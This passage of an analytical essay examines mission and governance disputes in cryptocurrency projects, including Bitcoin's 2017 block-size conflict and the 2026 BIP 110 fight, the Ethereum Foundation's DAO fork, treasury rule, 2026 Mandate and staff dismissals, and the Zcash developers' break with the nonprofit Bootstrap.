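Both sides could appeal to Nakamoto, whose founding paper describes Bitcoin as "a peer-to-peer electronic cash system". Supporters of larger blocks argued that cash has to be cheap to use, and that people would have to outbid one another for space on a network that handled four payments a second. Their opponents cared more that nobody, not even a majority of miners, could change the rules of the money over its users' objections. They could cite a June 2010 post in which Nakamoto wrote that "the core design was set in stone for the rest of its lifetime".

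But Nakamoto added the 1 MB limit later that year and, as Notland and colleagues point out, made early rule changes without discussing them first. Nakamoto had left the project by the time the two aims conflicted, so nobody could say with authority which should take priority.

People from the industry set up the Bitcoin Foundation in 2012. The foundation paid Gavin Andresen, who had taken over from Nakamoto as lead developer. In April 2015 one of its directors, Olivier Janssens, announced that it was effectively bankrupt. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology then hired Andresen and two other developers. Several more worked for Blockstream, a company that some of Bitcoin's leading developers had helped found in 2014.

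The foundation's collapse left developers looking for new employers and made those employers' interests more important. It did not stop the network, because the foundation had never controlled the rules. Blockstream was developing ways to move bitcoins outside the main ledger, and supporters of larger blocks suspected that it wanted to keep the ledger crowded.

### The New York Agreement

Andresen wanted larger blocks. In April 2015 he said he might have to "throw my weight around" and tell people who disagreed to find another project, but he turned out to have little influence. That August, Bitcoin XT, an alternative version of the software, adopted a plan for 8 MB blocks. The larger blocks would begin once 75% of a run of 1,000 blocks signalled support, according to *An Overview of Forks and Coordination in Blockchain Development* (2021). Eight companies pledged to back XT, but it never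 reached the threshold. The most popular rival plan, which also needed 75%, got support from more than 60% of blocks.

In February 2016 a group that included leading miners and developers proposed a compromise in a statement reproduced by cryptonewz (2016). They would support a hard fork to about 2 MB around July 2017, but only with "broad support across the entire Bitcoin community". They also assumed that Bitcoin would first adopt segregated witness, or SegWit. This soft fork moves signatures into a part of the block that old nodes don't count towards the limit, which makes room for more payments.

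Companies had a reason to want larger blocks, since an exchange or wallet provider can grow faster if its customers can make more payments. *Statoshi’s Satoshi Roundtable Review*, an account of a 2017 industry meeting, describes supporters of larger blocks as mostly "enterprises that want to see more near-term growth". Almost everyone at the meeting favoured SegWit, but miners were poorly represented, and only about 30% of them supported it that May.

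Digital Currency Group, an investor in dozens of Bitcoin start-ups, published the New York Agreement on 23 May 2017. According to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'*, the plan would lower the threshold for activating SegWit to 80% of mining power. A hard fork to 2 MB blocks would follow. The plan became known as SegWit2x. In CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's 'Segwit2x' Scaling Proposal*, Joshua Scigala, who ran the exchange Vaultoro, said the plan could help break "a stalemate that is causing bitcoin to stagnate".

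The signatories claimed to represent 58 companies in 22 countries, 83.28% of mining power and 20.5 million wallets, according to Brave New Coin's *Segwit2x, ‘The New York Agreement’*. crypto.news' *Silbert’s Agreement* (2017) counted 56 companies in 21 countries but gave the same share of mining power. The wallet figure was the least convincing because it included customers whom the companies had not necessarily consulted.

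The agreement also suffered because the signatories had negotiated it in private and then announced the result, whereas Bitcoin's developers normally debate proposals in public. In July the developer Btc Drak (2017), in *A Segwit2x BIP*, wrote that he was "utterly appalled" by the proposal's technical content, ethics and process, and argued that a hard fork needed consensus from everyone who used the network.

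### A threat from users

Supporters of SegWit had meanwhile found a way to pressure miners. An anonymous developer released Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 148 (BIP148), a "user-activated soft fork". From 1 August 2017, nodes running it would reject every block that did not signal support for SegWit.

A miner who ignored BIP148 could lose money in two ways. If exchanges and shops ran it, they would refuse the coins from that miner's blocks. BIP148's rules were also stricter than the old ones, so old nodes would accept its chain as valid. If that chain became the longer one, they would switch to it, and miners on the other chain would lose everything they had earned since the split. Users who ran BIP148 took a risk too, because with too few miners on their side, payments would slow down and their coins might become worthless.

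Some of SegWit's main developers opposed the threat. Pieter Wuille, who wrote much of SegWit, called BIP148 "unnecessarily risky", and Gregory Maxwell also rejected it. Both had co-founded Blockstream, so the episode is decent evidence that Blockstream did not control what users ran, whatever its influence over the main software.

The miners moved first. By the summer, more than 80% of mining power was marking its blocks "NYA" in support of the New York Agreement, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Miners Are Signaling Support for the New York Agreement* (2017). James Hilliard, an engineer, had found a way to make the agreement's version of SegWit compatible with the original. As Bitcoin Magazine explained, if 80% of miners rejected every block that did not signal for SegWit, the remaining blocks would meet the original 95% threshold too. The sequence was then quick:

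- On 20 July Hilliard's plan, BIP91, reached its threshold.
- On 1 August BIP148 took effect.
- On 8 August SegWit reached its original 95% threshold.
- On 24 August SegWit became active.

It is hard to say how much of this the threat caused. The miners had already promised in May to activate SegWit in return for larger blocks. But developers were arguing about BIP148 in April, before that agreement, and the deadline of 1 August gave miners a good reason not to wait. The threat probably sped up activation, though most of the large companies already wanted it.

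### Why the companies cancelled the increase

The second half of the agreement was much harder to carry out. A user who did nothing would keep running a node that rejected any block over the old limit, so the companies had to persuade people to install new software. Bitcoin Core, the software most nodes run, was unlikely to include the change. Bitcoin Magazine had predicted this at the start, mainly because the hard fork was contentious.

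Miners could have produced the larger blocks anyway, but the coins they earned on the new chain would have been worth only what people would pay for them. The old chain would have continued with fewer miners, and both groups would have called their coins Bitcoin.

On 8 November 2017 Mike Belshe, who ran the Bitcoin company BitGo, announced that he and five other leaders of the project were suspending the planned block size increase. *Segwit2x Final Steps* (Carvalho, 2017) quotes his message in full. Belshe wrote that they had "not built sufficient consensus for a clean blocksize upgrade" and that continuing could divide the community and set back Bitcoin's growth. He still thought larger blocks were necessary and expected rising fees to make this obvious. The companies had wanted larger blocks to help them grow, but gave them up partly to avoid a split that would have hurt growth.

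### How dissenters left with their coins

Some supporters of larger blocks, who thought SegWit was a poor way to add capacity, had already launched Bitcoin Cash on 1 August as a separate chain that allowed larger blocks. They designed it to be incompatible with Bitcoin and timed it for the same day as BIP148. It split off 12 hours and 20 minutes after BIP148 took effect.

To fork Redis, Valkey's developers needed only the code and people to work on it, but Bitcoin Cash also needed miners to produce blocks and exchanges to list the coin. Anyone who owned bitcoins at the moment of the split owned the same number of coins on both chains, so the dissenters could leave without giving up their savings. Holders could keep their coins on both chains or sell those on whichever chain they trusted less. No foundation owned the name Bitcoin, but exchanges and users kept using it for the original chain.

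Leaving Bitcoin let people who wanted low-fee payments pursue them without forcing larger blocks on everyone else. It also took away some of the strongest critics of small blocks, which probably made the original chain less likely to change. A week after the cancellation of Segwit2x, Smith (2017), in *Segwit2x Final Steps*, told a user who wanted low fees that Bitcoin was a store of value and "not supposed to be used for buying coffees with". Smith wrote from a bitcoin.com address and recommended Bitcoin Cash, so he may have been teasing, but he fairly described where the two sides had ended up.

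Users' power to refuse a rule change held in 2017. Companies with money and a clear motive tried to get past it but stopped when they could not win enough support. That protected the second reading of the mission, money that nobody controls, but did less to keep payments cheap. SegWit added some capacity, but a network with a tight limit tends to become expensive as demand grows, and its purpose can drift from everyday payments to savings without anyone changing a rule. In that respect one faction won, and the safeguard happened to favour it because keeping the old limit required no action.

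The phrase "nobody controls" is also an exaggeration. In March 2013 a faulty software release accidentally split the chain, and a few developers and pool operators agreed in a chat room to go back to the old version. One operator wrote that he could restore the old version's majority "single handedly". Notland and colleagues found that such concentrated power speeds up emergency repairs but has little effect when people disagree about a change. They also note that few users can judge the code themselves, so many trust the developers.

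### Stored data and the failure of BIP 110

In October 2025 Bitcoin's users began another fight over its purpose. People had been putting images and other files into payments, and a new release of Bitcoin Core raised its default limit on one way of attaching data from 83 bytes. Blocks with more data were already valid, so the change was not a hard fork in form or effect. The default only determined which payments a node would pass on before a miner put them in a block.

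Many users refused to go along. Bitcoin Knots, a version of the software that kept the old limit, grew to 17.4% of the nodes that outsiders could reach, according to *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026). This made little difference because a payment needs only one route to a willing pool, and the pool MARA sells a service that lets customers submit payments directly. By May 2026, pools with half the mining power had included large pieces of data in their blocks, even though 69% of reachable nodes still did not pass such data on by default.

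Money does not explain the pools' choice very well. Kumar found that payments with large data outputs supplied only 0.075% of the fees earned by the pools that accepted them. Pools were much faster to adopt a lower minimum fee. Pools with half the mining power had adopted it 43 days before Bitcoin Core did, and the payments it allowed supplied 3.1% of those pools' fees. Even that was tiny compared with the new bitcoins that miners receive for each block, but lowering the minimum took only a change of settings.

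Opponents of stored data then tried to write their limit into the rules. In *BIP 110*, Ohm (2025) proposed a one-year soft fork that would ban most pieces of data over 256 bytes and restore the 83-byte limit. He argued that Bitcoin's fundamental purpose was to be money. He also wrote that a miner collects one fee for including a file, but every node operator has to download and store it unpaid. The old argument against large blocks also concerned the cost of running a node.

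The company Strategy, a large holder of bitcoins, made the main objection in *110 Reasons BIP 110 Is a Bad Idea* (2026). The article shares the proposal's aims but questions whether a dispute over valid transactions that pay their fees justifies changing the rules. Users who want money that nobody controls can reasonably worry about a majority deciding which transactions are legitimate.

BIP 110 needed 55% of blocks to signal support. Otherwise, its nodes would reject all blocks without the signal from 8 August 2026, much as BIP148 had done. The next day, Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, proposed marking it as closed, and the developer Murch replied that just under 2.5% of blocks had signalled. Miners had found two blocks on BIP 110's chain while finding 134 on Bitcoin's.

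| Attempt | Type of change | Support among miners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegWit, August 2017 | Stricter rules | About 30% in May, over 80% by July | Adopted |
| Increase to 2 MB, November 2017 | Looser rules | 83% claimed in May | Cancelled |
| BIP 110, August 2026 | Stricter rules | Just under 2.5% of blocks | Minority chain stalled |

Miners supported the 2 MB plan, but not enough users did. Almost no miners supported BIP 110, although it had committed users. One supporter estimated that 18,000 nodes were enforcing BIP 110, but this is weak evidence of support because one person can run many nodes. A node gives its owner bargaining power only if miners want to sell coins to that owner or to people who trust the node. BIP148 probably worked better because the exchanges and wallet companies already wanted SegWit.

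Users are therefore in a much stronger position when they defend an existing rule than when they try to add one. In 2017 people could stop the increase by leaving their software alone, but in 2026 supporters of BIP 110 had to install new software whose rules cut them off from nearly everyone else. This safeguard can stop a powerful group from loosening the rules, but it does little against a use of Bitcoin that the rules have always allowed.

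The losing side again chose to leave. Luke Dashjr, who wrote BIP 110's original draft, maintains that its chain is the real Bitcoin and that the other miners attempted a "hostile hard fork". In *Draft BIP*, he acknowledges that only about 0.15% of the earlier mining power remained on that chain. With so little power, the chain would have taken about 25 years to reach the next adjustment that makes blocks easier to find. His group has since made its own hard fork, with a new mining method that existing Bitcoin machines cannot use.

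## The Ethereum Foundation: growth targets and a written mandate

The Bitcoin Foundation ran out of money, and Bitcoin kept running without it. Ethereum, a rival blockchain that launched in 2015, still has a foundation with a large treasury, and people have argued for years about what the foundation should do. In 2025 the Ethereum Foundation appointed two directors who promised speed, metrics and closer work with institutions. In March 2026 its board published the Mandate, which ranks a set of principles above growth. By the end of June both directors had left, and the Foundation had cut about a fifth of its jobs.

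Ethereum records payments in its currency, ether, and runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money according to their code. Its founders advertised applications that nobody could stop. One of the Foundation's "non-negotiable objectives" in *Ethereum Foundation Treasury Policy* (Wang, 2025) is still that applications should follow their code "without any possibility" of censorship, fraud, downtime or outside interference. Ethereum's users made a large exception to this principle before the network was a year old.

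### The DAO and the rewritten ledger

In spring 2016 thousands of people put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. On 17 June an attacker exploited a mistake in the code. The contract sent an investor's money before it reduced that investor's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether into an offshoot of the fund, where The DAO's rules froze it for about four weeks.

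Ethereum's developers used the time to write a hard fork that moved The DAO's ether to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw their money. It left other people's payments unchanged. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July, but people who refused kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split then owned coins on both chains, as also happened with Bitcoin Cash a year later.

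Supporters of the fork argued that code is a way of carrying out an agreement, and that no investor had agreed to be robbed. The stolen ether was more than 4% of all ether. Ethereum planned to let people validate blocks in proportion to the ether they put up, so the thief might later have gained real power over the network. The stolen ether was also still frozen, so a rescue could work without undoing anyone else's trades.

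Opponents answered that The DAO's terms made the code itself the agreement, so the attacker had only done what the contract allowed. If users could reverse this transfer, a government could ask them to reverse others, and victims of smaller thefts could expect no help. Vitalik Buterin, an Ethereum co-founder, and several other leading developers also had reputations to protect, because they had agreed to serve as The DAO's curators, who approved the addresses it could send money to.

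The opponents were right that the rescue broke the promise. "Without any possibility" allows no exceptions, and users made one because the loss was so large. The opponents' fear that one rescue would lead to others has held up less well. In November 2017 an accident locked up more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and Ethereum's users never adopted a similar rescue. In practice, the promise now seems to be that applications run as programmed unless nearly everyone agrees to interfere. That is weaker than the original wording, but a single company or government would still find it hard to exploit.

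### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation could not have ordered the fork, because Ethereum's node operators choose their own software, as Bitcoin's do. It still cannot order one, and acknowledges in the Mandate that it "cannot force hard forks or protocol changes" (Ethereum Foundation, 2026).

The Foundation's influence comes mostly from paying people. It employs researchers and developers, gives grants and organises the Devcon conferences. One of its staff ran the calls where developers from different teams plan upgrades. The Foundation has no formal power over the network, but it can do a lot to speed up or delay a change.

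In April 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) listed four board members: Buterin; Aya Miyaguchi, its president and former executive director; Patrick Storchenegger, its Swiss lawyer; and Hsiao-Wei Wang, also one of the two new executive directors. The board sets the Foundation's vision, appoints the executive directors and can dismiss them, while ether holders, users and staff have no vote.

Buterin may matter more than the whole board. When traders campaigned for a new leader in January 2025, he replied that "the person deciding the new EF leadership team is me", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin defends Ethereum Foundation leader Aya Miyaguchi amid community attack*. Péter Szilágyi, who had led work on Geth, the Foundation's node software, complained about Buterin's influence in a 2024 letter to the Foundation's leaders, which he published the next year. According to The Block's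 *Former Ethereum Foundation developer questions Buterin's influence, sparking debate* (2025), he described a small inner circle that shaped Ethereum, and he worried about pay disparities and outsiders capturing the Foundation.

### A budget that follows the price of ether

The Foundation received a large holding of ether when the network launched and sells some of it to pay its bills, according to cryptonewz. No sponsor can take this money away, so the Foundation doesn't have the fear of losing a sponsor that drove Ruby Central's board, but its budget shrinks whenever the price of ether falls.

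In June 2025 Wang published a rule for managing this. The Foundation would spend a share *A* of its treasury each year and keep *B* years of spending in assets valued in ordinary currency. The reserve is therefore *A* × *B* of the treasury, and the rest stays in ether. Wang set *A* at 15% and *B* at 2.5 years. Over five years, she planned to lower *A* roughly in a straight line to 5%, a rate she called common for endowments. The table applies both rates to an imaginary treasury of $1 billion.

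| | Spending 15% | Spending 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $150 million | $50 million |
| Reserve in ordinary currency | $375 million | $125 million |
| Left in ether | $625 million | $875 million |
| Yearly budget if the price of ether halves | $103 million | $28 million |
| Yearly growth needed to replace what it spends | 17.6% | 5.3% |

The last row is the best argument for the lower rate. A foundation that spends 15% of its assets a year needs the rest to grow by almost 18% a year to stay the same size. Bank interest won't provide that, so its survival depends on ether becoming more valuable. That gives its directors a reason to care about the price, whatever their principles. At 5%, interest and the fees that Ethereum pays to people who help validate blocks might provide most of the growth needed.

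The rule also makes the budget more sensitive to ether's price as the spending rate falls. If the reserve always covers 2.5 years of spending, a lower rate means a smaller reserve and more of the treasury in ether. In the example, halving ether's price cuts the budget by 31% at the higher spending rate and by 44% at the lower one. The Foundation could fix this by holding more years of spending in reserve.

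How firm an endowment rule is depends on the people who apply it. Wang's policy lets the board and management review both numbers at regular intervals and spend more in years they consider pivotal. They had already used that reason to justify spending 15% in 2025 and 2026.

### Pressure for growth

By the start of 2025, many ether investors were unhappy. *Ethereum, beset by infighting, sags behind other tokens in a bull market* (McGrath, 2025) reported that ether had done worse than the rest of a rising market over the previous year and that a veteran developer was leaving because of conflict at the Foundation. The Logic described a year of controversy over conflicts of interest and ground lost to Solana, a competing blockchain. Some people blamed Miyaguchi, then the executive director.

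Buterin rejected the campaign against Miyaguchi but reorganised the leadership. Wang, a researcher at the Foundation, and Tomasz Stańczak, who had founded the Ethereum software company Nethermind, became co-executive directors that spring. The board expected Stańczak to serve for two years and let him stay involved with Nethermind and venture investments. It disclosed these outside interests, but allowed them just after a row about conflicts of interest.

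In *The Ethereum Foundation's Next Chapter*, Wang and Stańczak (2025) promised to help companies and institutions adopt Ethereum. Stańczak wrote that the Foundation would focus on "speed of execution, accountability, clear goals, objectives, and metrics to track". Their technical goals for the year were to increase the network's capacity and make it easier to use. They also wrote that the Foundation still based its choices on its values of censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security.

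Stańczak announced his departure after less than a year. *An update from Tomasz* (Stańczak, 2026) lists two network upgrades, faster decisions and more openness to institutions among the results. It also cites Ethereum's growing share of the market for stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Stańczak wrote that more people now saw ether as a store of value. He explained that his ability to act independently at the Foundation was diminishing.

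This could be an early case of Nguyen's application capture, in which an organization interprets its old values through a metric. Market share and ether's standing featured prominently in Stańczak's account, but he also described more work on security and censorship resistance, and an advisory group that warned senior staff against "false steps". Eleven months was probably too short for lasting drift, and the board could still replace the people in charge. In 2025 the Foundation mainly changed how it spent its time and whom it tried to please.

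### What the Mandate requires

The Foundation began to change direction before the Mandate came out. In February 2026 Bastian Aue, who succeeded Stańczak as co-executive director, said the Foundation's job was to ensure that people built "real permissionless infrastructure, cypherpunk at its core", according to Blockchain Commons. The cypherpunks were programmers who wanted to use cryptography to protect individuals from governments and companies.

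The board published the 38-page Mandate on 13 March. In Ethereum Foundation's *The Promise of Ethereum* (2026), it described the text as "part constitution, part manifesto, and part guide" and wrote that habits and informal understanding had to become explicit as the system matured. The basic principle is that users have the final say over their identities, assets and actions. Four properties serve it, and the Foundation may not trade any of them away:

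- Censorship resistance means that nobody can selectively block valid uses of the network.
- Open source means that all code and specifications are public and anyone can fork them.
- Privacy means that systems reveal no more about users than necessary, and nothing against their interests.
- Security means that software does what it claims to do and nothing else.

These are the values that Wang and Stańczak had listed a year earlier. The board added a ranking. The Foundation supports wider adoption only where it is compatible with the four properties, and the board wrote that "a billion users in a centralized silo is not a success". It also promised not to promote short-term price movements. Success would depend on how much control users have over their own affairs and how well they can cooperate without giving it up. Nobody has a unit for measuring this, so a growth metric could hardly replace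 the goal, but it would also be hard to prove that the board had failed.

When two workable designs compete, the mandate requires the Foundation to choose the one that gives intermediaries less power over users, even if the other would be ready sooner. For example, if one design sends payments to the network through a private relay run by trusted partners, the Foundation should prefer a design that is open from the start, even if the relay is convenient and its backers promise to open it up later. Projects the Foundation supports must also promise never to abandon their open-source licences, which would rule out the kind of change HashiCorp made to Terraform.

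The Foundation may still work with products that don't meet all these requirements, but only as a short-term tactic. The work must permanently reduce central control, avoid creating a worse dependence than the one it replaces, and bring a fully compliant alternative closer. The board left other compromises to people outside the Foundation.

The long-term goal is for Ethereum to pass the "walkaway test", meaning it would keep working and developing if the Foundation and today's main developers disappeared. To get there, the Foundation plans to do only critical work that nobody else will reliably do, hand it over once somebody can, and gradually become less important. The board acknowledged that earlier attempts to create other stewards for Ethereum had died out, and that in groups of supposedly equal organisations, one had often come to dominate the rest.

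The board also warned that "like water, standards tend to flow from high to low". It therefore began with very strict standards, so that even after some erosion it would not expect "any material compromise within our lifetimes". This is reasonable if standards slip slowly, but it helps less if a later board reinterprets the text, because a strict text is as easy to reinterpret as a loose one. For example, in the Mandate's discussion of security, the board wrote that "no social layer should override protocol guarantees lightly", but people who supported The DAO fork could say that they had not acted lightly.

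### Who could enforce it

The board wrote the Mandate, interprets it, and appoints the managers who carry it out. No outside body has to approve an exception. The Swiss supervisor checks that a foundation uses its assets for its legal purpose, but the Foundation's legal purpose is in its founding deed. The board called the Mandate a clarification of an existing purpose. An interested person who complained would therefore probably have to argue that the board had violated the deed. Showing that it had broken the Mandate would help but might not be enough.

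The board put a copy of the Mandate on the Ethereum blockchain, where it is practically impossible to delete, whereas Mozilla only had to edit a web page to remove its promise about selling data. The Foundation could still publish a new version of the Mandate or ignore the old one. Critics could use the permanent copy to prove that the promise had changed, but it would not give them any power over the board.

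The only penalty in the Mandate is a joke licence, the Source Seppuku License, which the board placed next to the account of the Foundation's aims. Its terms oblige anyone who breaks them to kill themselves with a sword. defiprime's *The EF's Spring 2026 Reshuffle* identifies it as an older satirical licence from internet culture. The board added that it wished the Foundation would "fall on its own sword" if it failed in its promise to Ethereum.

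A better safeguard is the Foundation's lack of formal power over the network. If its board decided to favour a company that wanted to censor payments, it would still have to persuade node operators to install the software. But the board could also do harm by failing to act, for instance if it stopped funding privacy research, and users cannot veto that.

### The departures and the cuts

The Foundation changed quickly in 2026:

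- At the end of February, Stańczak left.
- In early June, Wang left too, after a sabbatical, and Aue took on a larger interim role.
- On 23 June, the Foundation dismissed 54 people, about 20% of its staff, and reorganised the rest.
- On 29 July, it announced a new board member.

The Block's *Ethereum Foundation cuts 20% of its workforce* (2026) also lists senior manager Josh Stark and the protocol team's leaders among those who had resigned. Unchained counted nine senior departures between January and June and reported a budget cut of about 40%. It said Buterin expected yearly spending to fall from about 15% of the treasury to about 5% by 2030, with smaller conferences and a narrower effort to attract institutions.

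Several commentators blamed the Mandate for the resignations, according to Protos' *Bizarre Ethereum Foundation anime letter blamed for mass resignations*. That is plausible for some of the resignations, but not everyone who left gave it as their reason, and Stańczak had announced his exit a month before the Mandate came out. The plan to spend less is also older than the Mandate. Wang published the 5% target in June 2025, when she and Stańczak were in charge, and Stańczak had commented on the draft.

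In the Ethereum Foundation's *The EF's new structure* (2026), management attributed the job cuts to both the Mandate and the treasury policy, and said it wanted to continue critical work "without excessive disruption from short-term market movements". The cut was much larger than the spending rule alone required. If annual spending fell in a straight line from 15% to 5% of the treasury over five years, it would reach 13% after one year, lowering the budget by only about 13% if the treasury kept its value. In the example of the $1 billion treasury, that step would produce a 40% cut only if the price of ether also halved. The Foundation may have had other reasons to move faster, but the example shows how much a fall in ether's price can add to a planned reduction. Such a cut would also be awkward for a policy that promised to spend more in downturns.

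One of the cuts, the closing of the Privacy and Scaling Explorations unit, will test the Mandate directly. Only months earlier, Stańczak had credited the unit with work on practical privacy tools. The Foundation still lists privacy among its protocol team's tasks, so it has not dropped the principle. Whether the remaining staff can do the same work will show its commitment to privacy better than its written statements do.

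The new board member was the security researcher Pascal Caversaccio (pcaversaccio), who had advised the board on the Mandate and defended it in the press. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) appointed him for one year without pay. Buterin, Miyaguchi and Storchenegger stayed on, while Wang was no longer listed. The Foundation seems to be relying on like-minded directors to preserve its mission, as do many of the charities Hart and Zingales discuss. This should help the board resist pressure from investors, but it makes directors less likely to object if the board itself misreads the Mandate.

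### A pledge for the staff

In November 2026 Kayleen Fulton, a former employee who had led the Protocol Support team, sued the Foundation, Aue, Buterin and others over how the Foundation had introduced the Mandate. *Ethereum Foundation Allegedly Fired Cancer Patient Who Objected to Suicide Pledge* (Torpey, 2026) describes her complaint in detail. The complaint is one side's account, and no court has ruled on it.

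According to Fulton, 79 employees voted to remove the suicide passage from a draft in February, and one of them mentioned a colleague who had died by suicide the year before. Buterin promised significant changes, but the board kept the passage as part of an illustration. On 20 March Aue told staff to commit to the Mandate by the following Monday or the Foundation would treat them as having resigned. He said the passage was a cultural reference and "not meant to be taken literally".

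Fulton and a colleague, Trent Van Epps, then sent the board a letter from 53 members of the protocol department. The members supported the Mandate's general direction but would not affirm it under threat, and said they were not resigning. Aue accepted the letter as a commitment and let them keep their jobs. On 6 April he dismissed Fulton and Van Epps. Fulton says Aue praised her record and gave no reason. She had told the Foundation two weeks earlier that she had cancer, and she is also suing for disability discrimination. In May, lawyers for the Foundation's Singapore affiliate denied any unlawful conduct.

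Buterin allegedly told Fulton after her dismissal that he was struggling with "what kind of dynamics you want to reward", and worried that if "making a stink" worked, others would do the same (Tomlin, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation sued for firing employee who opposed 'suicide pledge'*). He had taken a similar position towards traders in January 2025, when refusing to reward pressure protected the Foundation from people who wanted a higher ether price. If he treated staff the same way, he discouraged the people best placed to notice a breach of the Mandate from speaking up.

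The crypto lawyer Gabriel Shapiro defended the Foundation, calling the Mandate one of Ethereum's "most important and culturally relevant moments" and arguing that no reasonable person could read the passage as a real demand. He is probably right about the passage, but the letter's signatories objected to the threat of dismissal, and showing that the passage was a joke does not answer that objection. A board that wants to restore a mission has good reason to hire people who believe in it. But forcing existing staff to affirm a text within days is a poor way to find out who does, because people who need the salary will sign anyway.

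### Is the Mandate a restoration?

In DL News' *Ethereum bulls clash over manifesto '180' that reaffirms cypherpunk ideals*, Kydo, chief of staff at the Ethereum company Eigen Labs, calls the Mandate "a 180" that undid most of the work Stańczak had come to do. Other critics, including a former Foundation researcher, an investor and a manager at the exchange Coinbase, pointed out that ether had risen 130% since the low point of the last downturn while Bitcoin had risen 348%. They also worried about newer rivals such as Tempo, a blockchain for stablecoins backed by the payments company Stripe.

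Caversaccio replied that without principles every system eventually becomes another way to control people. Evgeny Gaevoy, who runs the trading firm Wintermute, gave a more measured defence, saying he thought only the Foundation had the resources and reach to keep the cypherpunk project alive. He was certain this would not help the price of ether in the short term, and thought it would help in the long term only if the project succeeded.

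The two sides disagree less about principles than this suggests. Aue described the four properties as what makes Ethereum "relevant and competitive", according to Bankless. Stańczak likewise credited Ethereum's success with institutions to its neutrality, decentralisation and record of never going offline. If both are right, weakening the properties would eventually drive away the institutions too. They mainly disagree about how much the Foundation should do to attract institutions, and whether Ethereum can safely wait while less principled rivals sign up banks.

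The Mandate does well on substance as a revision of the Foundation's mission. Its supporters can justify it from Ethereum's original purpose without mentioning the budget, and the four properties were already the Foundation's stated values. The procedure was weaker, because the board had the authority to act without anyone else's agreement and, by Fulton's account, overrode a staff vote on one passage. A later board could use the same authority to rewrite the mission in the opposite direction.

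The endowment seems more likely to have worked as a safeguard. Investors and companies with a clear interest in growth spent more than a year pressing the Foundation, but the board chose a direction that many of them disliked. They could criticise the Foundation or sell their ether, but none of them could cut off its money. The Foundation still had to give up a good deal of its work to make that independence last.

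### Growth moves to another organisation

Some of the pressure for growth has since moved outside the Foundation. Ethlabs, a nonprofit with links to researchers who had left the Foundation, launched the day before the June job cuts. It aims to speed up Ethereum's technical development and help institutions adopt it. Its backers are Joseph Lubin, an Ethereum co-founder who had called for new leadership in 2025, and two companies that hold ether as an investment, BitMine and SharpLink. The venture capital firm a16z has gone further and argued that crypto projects no longer need foundations.

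Ethlabs fits the Mandate in one respect, since the board had written that compromises to gain adoption belonged outside the Foundation. It might also help Ethereum pass the walkaway test by giving developers another employer. But BitMine and SharpLink profit directly when ether rises, and the Foundation is shrinking as they begin to fund research. If Ethlabs hires most of the people who understand the protocol, its backers could gain the kind of influence over Ethereum that Synadia has over NATS. Users could still refuse an upgrade they disliked, as Bitcoin users did in 2017, but they would have fewer independent developers to write an alternative.

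## Zcash: a nonprofit board and the developers who left

Researchers left the Ethereum Foundation a few at a time, but at Zcash, a smaller blockchain, almost the entire development team left its nonprofit owner in January 2026. The nonprofit's board had refused, on the terms offered, to sell the team's main product to a company that the chief executive planned to run. About two months later the developers bought the product for far more than the board had first been offered.

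### A company inside a charity

Zcash launched in 2016 as private digital money. Anyone can look up a Bitcoin payment on the public ledger, but a "shielded" Zcash payment hides the sender, the recipient and the amount. Shielded payments use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a payment is valid without revealing those details. Zcash also allows ordinary visible payments, so users' privacy depends partly on how easy their wallet app makes it to send shielded ones.

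Part of the money for Zcash's development came from newly created coins. Miners earn these coins, as they do in Bitcoin, but the protocol diverted a share to a development fund. The recipients included the Electric Coin Company (ECC), which had led development since the launch, and the Zcash Foundation, a separate nonprofit. Capozzalo and Russo (2026) point out in *Zcash Team Exits* that this funding paid for products without settling who would control them.

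In 2020, the owners of ECC, Zcash's main developer, donated their shares to Bootstrap, a new 501(c)(3) charity, according to Bootstrap's *Understanding the Situation*. This gave ECC the same structure as Mozilla, in which a charity owns a company. Bootstrap's board later quoted Firefox's claim that it could put users first because it had no shareholders to please.

In 2024 ECC released Zashi, a phone wallet. During 2025 the amount of ZEC, Zcash's coin, in one large shielded pool rose from about 1 million to about 4 million, roughly a quarter of all coins. Cypherpunk Technologies' *Cypherpunk Makes $5M Investment into Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL)* (2026) credits Zashi's simple design for the rise. Cypherpunk has a financial stake in that claim because it owns a lot of ZEC and has invested in the wallet. The wallet also earned fees when users swapped currencies, at an annual rate of $4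 million to $5 million in late 2025.

### An offer of $1.5 million

In October 2025 the price of ZEC doubled in less than a week, and an outside promoter, whom Bootstrap does not name, began discussing an investment. Under the eventual plan, a new for-profit company would take over Zashi and hire its developers. Josh Swihart, chief executive of both Bootstrap and ECC, would run the new company. Bootstrap would receive $1.5 million over nine years.

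The board did not object to outside money. It had spent much of 2024 and 2025 looking for ways to raise funds, and one idea was to sell a token for use in Zashi. It objected to the price and the schedule, which Bootstrap's *Deal Timeline* (2026) sets out from the board's side:

- On 23 November Swihart sent the board an outline of the deal.
- On 3 December he sent the first formal documents and asked for signatures.
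- On 13 December he replaced them with a different structure, two hours before a call with the lawyers.
- On 20 December the promoter pressed the board to sign by 1 January.
- On 26 December the accounting firm Deloitte declined to value the wallet because there was too little time.

The board's complaint about the deadline is stronger than its complaint about going 60 days without documents. Twelve days over Christmas were not enough for an independent valuation, as Deloitte's refusal suggests. The board counted the 60 days from 4 October, when it first met the promoter and nobody had made concrete plans.

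The staff had grievances too. In letters the board later answered in Bootstrap's *Responding to Concerns*, one employee wrote that the team had worked underfunded for years while the board was absent, and that the directors got involved only when there was money. The staff also told the board it could either take the $1.5 million or get nothing when everyone left.

### What a charity must show before selling to insiders

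Any deal between a US charity and its insiders, including the sale of an asset, must be at a fair price. The tax rules cover anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, so an executive cannot avoid them by resigning first. They also cover a company if insiders own more than 35% of it.

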